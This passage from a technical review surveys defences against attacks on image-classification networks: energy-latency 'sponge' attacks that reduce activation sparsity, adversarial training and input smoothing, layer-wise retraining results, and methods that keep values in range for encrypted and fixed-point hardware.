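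Krithivasan and colleagues suggest monitoring running time or energy instead, which doesn't require access to the activations. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, running time on a simulated accelerator varied by nearly 10% across 500 ordinary images. Their attack with a perturbation budget added 12% to 43%, depending on the network, so the smallest increase would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Without a budget, the attack added at least 37%. Detecting attacks that preserve the label requires some measurement of this kind, since a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers may miss them, as Gu and colleagues note.

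Gu and colleagues favour limiting the work that a system admits to a computationally heavy stage over trying to recognise every attack. A convolutional network with a fixed structure already has such a limit, because an attack on sparsity can at most restore all the multiplications that zeros would have saved. A designer can plan for that maximum, but then gives up much of the benefit of skipping zeros. Krithivasan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has 600 milliseconds to react. In that time, their simulated accelerator processes almost 30 frames with VGG-16 normally and 21 under attack.

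### Thresholding, adversarial training and smoothing

Krithivasan and colleagues also tried to restore the lost zeros with three low-overhead defences. They tested these against their white-box attack without a budget and assumed that the attacker would not adapt. None worked well. Reducing the attack's effect on sparsity by 8% lowered accuracy on clean images by 4%. (Elsewhere the paper reports a 6–8% reduction for a 5% loss of accuracy.) If an attack has lowered sparsity from 60% to 35%, an 8% improvement brings it back to only 37% or 38%.

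Activation thresholding sets every activation below a chosen value to zero, with a separate value for each layer. Thresholds that didn't reduce accuracy had almost no effect on the attack, although the method should work well against an attack that activates many units weakly. This may be because the attack's objective favors increasing an activation until it reaches about 0.1, which may be as large as many activations that the network relies on.

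Thresholding might work better against uniform inputs. In the earlier invented example, a flat image produces an activation of 0.2 everywhere in the channels with a shift of 0.2. A cut-off just above 0.2 would set all of those activations to zero, but would remove only 14% of the units that a textured image activates in the same channels. Real channels have many different shifts, so a cut-off would separate flat images from textured ones less cleanly.

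They also tried adversarial training, adding attack images to the training set and retraining the network, with similarly poor results. The retraining they describe includes no penalty on density. The network already labels most of their attack images correctly, so ordinary training on labels does little to make its activations sparser on those images. Retraining with a density penalty would test the idea more fairly.

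Input smoothing removes fine detail before the image reaches the network. On one CIFAR-10 network, reducing each colour value to 4 bits or compressing the image as a JPEG at quality 85 weakened the attack by 5–6% and reduced accuracy by 5%. Rounding to 4 bits moves a value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so larger changes remain. If the attack uses nearly uniform images, smoothing could help the attack by making them more uniform.

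Müller and Quiring's fine-tuning experiment was more encouraging, although they intended it to save energy on non-adversarial images. Further training on uniform photographs raised ResNet-18's sparsity on other uniform photographs by 4.5% on average.

The 4.5% gain in sparsity from fine-tuning was measured on only 216 photographs, and the effects on accuracy and sponge examples were not reported. Near-uniform noise lowers ResNet-18's sparsity from 40.8% to 29.0%. The same gain on that noise would recover about a tenth of the loss if 4.5% is a relative increase, or nearly 40% if it is in percentage points.

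### Which layers to retrain

A defender who retrains a network may not need to change all of it. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules and trained each network on ordinary images. They then gave some modules fresh weights and trained only those on adversarial images. They also did the reverse, retraining some modules of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images.

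On CIFAR-10, retraining the early modules made the networks much more resistant to a 200-step PGD attack on the label, but retraining only the late modules did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining just the first two modules on ordinary images removed the resistance and barely changed clean accuracy. As the cut-off for retraining moved through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

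The early layers stood out less clearly on ImageNet's larger images than on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50, the middle modules also mattered, which Siddiqui and Breuel attribute partly to the first modules having few parameters.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that steering begins in the first layers. They argue that these layers turn a small perturbation into combinations of activation values that ordinary images never produce, and that later layers cannot classify these combinations consistently. In two-dimensional maps of ResNet-50's activations, clean and attacked images differ after the first block and barely overlap after the fourth. Such maps distort distances, so the retraining results are stronger evidence.

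But retraining shows which layers a defence works in, and the attack may have most of its effect in other layers. Suppose a perturbation grows by the same factor in every layer. Removing 90% of it in the first layer would leave a tenth as much in every later layer, even though it grows no faster in the first layer than in the others. This would also reconcile the result with the large jumps that Yun and colleagues measured near the output, since a late jump has little to enlarge if the early layers pass on little of the perturbation.

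Later work supports the importance of early layers only indirectly. In 2022, Khalooei and colleagues found the largest relative differences near the input. In 2023, Ghose and colleagues retrained the last group of blocks in a ResNet-50 for a new task and still defeated the network, although they had retrained it on ordinary images. Neither repeated the block-wise experiment, and none of these studies measured density. Müller and Quiring see most of the density effect in the first few layers, so a similar experiment with sponge examples would naturally start there.

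In the maps, the activations of clean and attacked images overlapped closely after adversarial training, although some attacks still succeeded. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that detectors designed for undefended networks fail on adversarially trained ones, but they did not run a detector. The 93% that Yun and colleagues measured doesn't settle whether these detectors fail, because it also counts attacks that failed to change the label.

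### Keeping values in range

A defence against overflow only has to keep each value between two limits, so it can offer stronger assurance than a measured improvement. Kern and colleagues do this for encrypted networks without special training or changes to the trained weights. They change how engineers choose the interval on which each polynomial must be accurate.

Suppose a unit subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's, with brightness between 0 and 1. If neighbouring pixels in the sample images differ by at most 0.3, the usual method gives an interval from −0.3 to 0.3. Kern and colleagues would use −1 to 1, because an allowed image can have a black pixel next to a white one.

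For deeper layers, a program called a verifier computes limits on each pre-activation that are proven to hold for every allowed input. A polynomial is then fitted on the interval between those limits, and its largest possible error is included when the limits for the next layer are computed. Without that step, small errors in early layers could push later values outside their computed limits.

Wider intervals make the polynomials less accurate. For the degree-2 replacement for the ReLU shown earlier, doubling the interval doubles the largest error. The cost in accuracy was nevertheless small:

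| Network | Accuracy, sampled intervals | Accuracy, proven intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 71.86% | 71.86% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 69.54% | 69.50% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 77.28% | 75.13% |

The largest loss, about 2 percentage points, was in the network that had failed on 46.7% of altered images. With proven intervals, the same search found no failures in any of the four networks.

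A theorem guarantees that no failures occur on any allowed input, hostile or not, as long as the numerical routines behind the error limits are correct. It doesn't guarantee the accuracies, which were measured on particular datasets. It also doesn't cover inputs outside the allowed set, such as a pixel brighter than white. The server can't see encrypted pixels, so the user's software has to ensure that they are in range. Even then, the theorem doesn't stop an attacker from changing the label with values that stay in range.

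Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, change the training to limit each layer's output. They study hardware on which numbers wrap around, so that in 8-bit arithmetic 127 + 1 becomes −128. After each layer, their method computes the average squared value of the output, which they call its energy. If this exceeds the previous layer's energy or a fixed maximum, the method scales the whole output down until its energy is within both limits. The maximum is 1.2 times the 99th percentile of the energies of training images at the start of the network.

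One experiment trained a small transformer on MNIST, with three runs per setting. With wrapping arithmetic and no scaling, 11.7% to 13.9% of activations overflowed at precisions from 6 to 16 bits, and accuracy was close to guessing. With scaling, at most 0.012% overflowed, and accuracy reached 86.6% at 12 bits, compared with 89.2% for the ordinary full-precision network.

The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the version without scaling had failed to learn at all. In a fairer comparison, which converted an already trained network to 12 bits, scaling reduced overflow from 0.79% to 0.04% and raised accuracy from 75% to 84%.

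This guarantee is much weaker than the one for encrypted networks because it limits only the average energy of a layer's output, not individual values. Each layer outputs 1,024 values, and the number format holds values from −4 to just under 4. At the highest energy observed in the 12-bit network, 0.37, a single value could reach 19 if the others were close to zero. To rule out every overflow, the energy limit would have to be about 0.016. The scaling also happens after overflowing values wrap around, so it cannot repair a value that has already changed sign.

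Even the measured overflow rate of 0.009% would mean about one overflow for every three images, if it covers only the 4,096 values that the four layers output per image. Hamadouche and Hussain used only ordinary test images, so the rate under attack could be higher.
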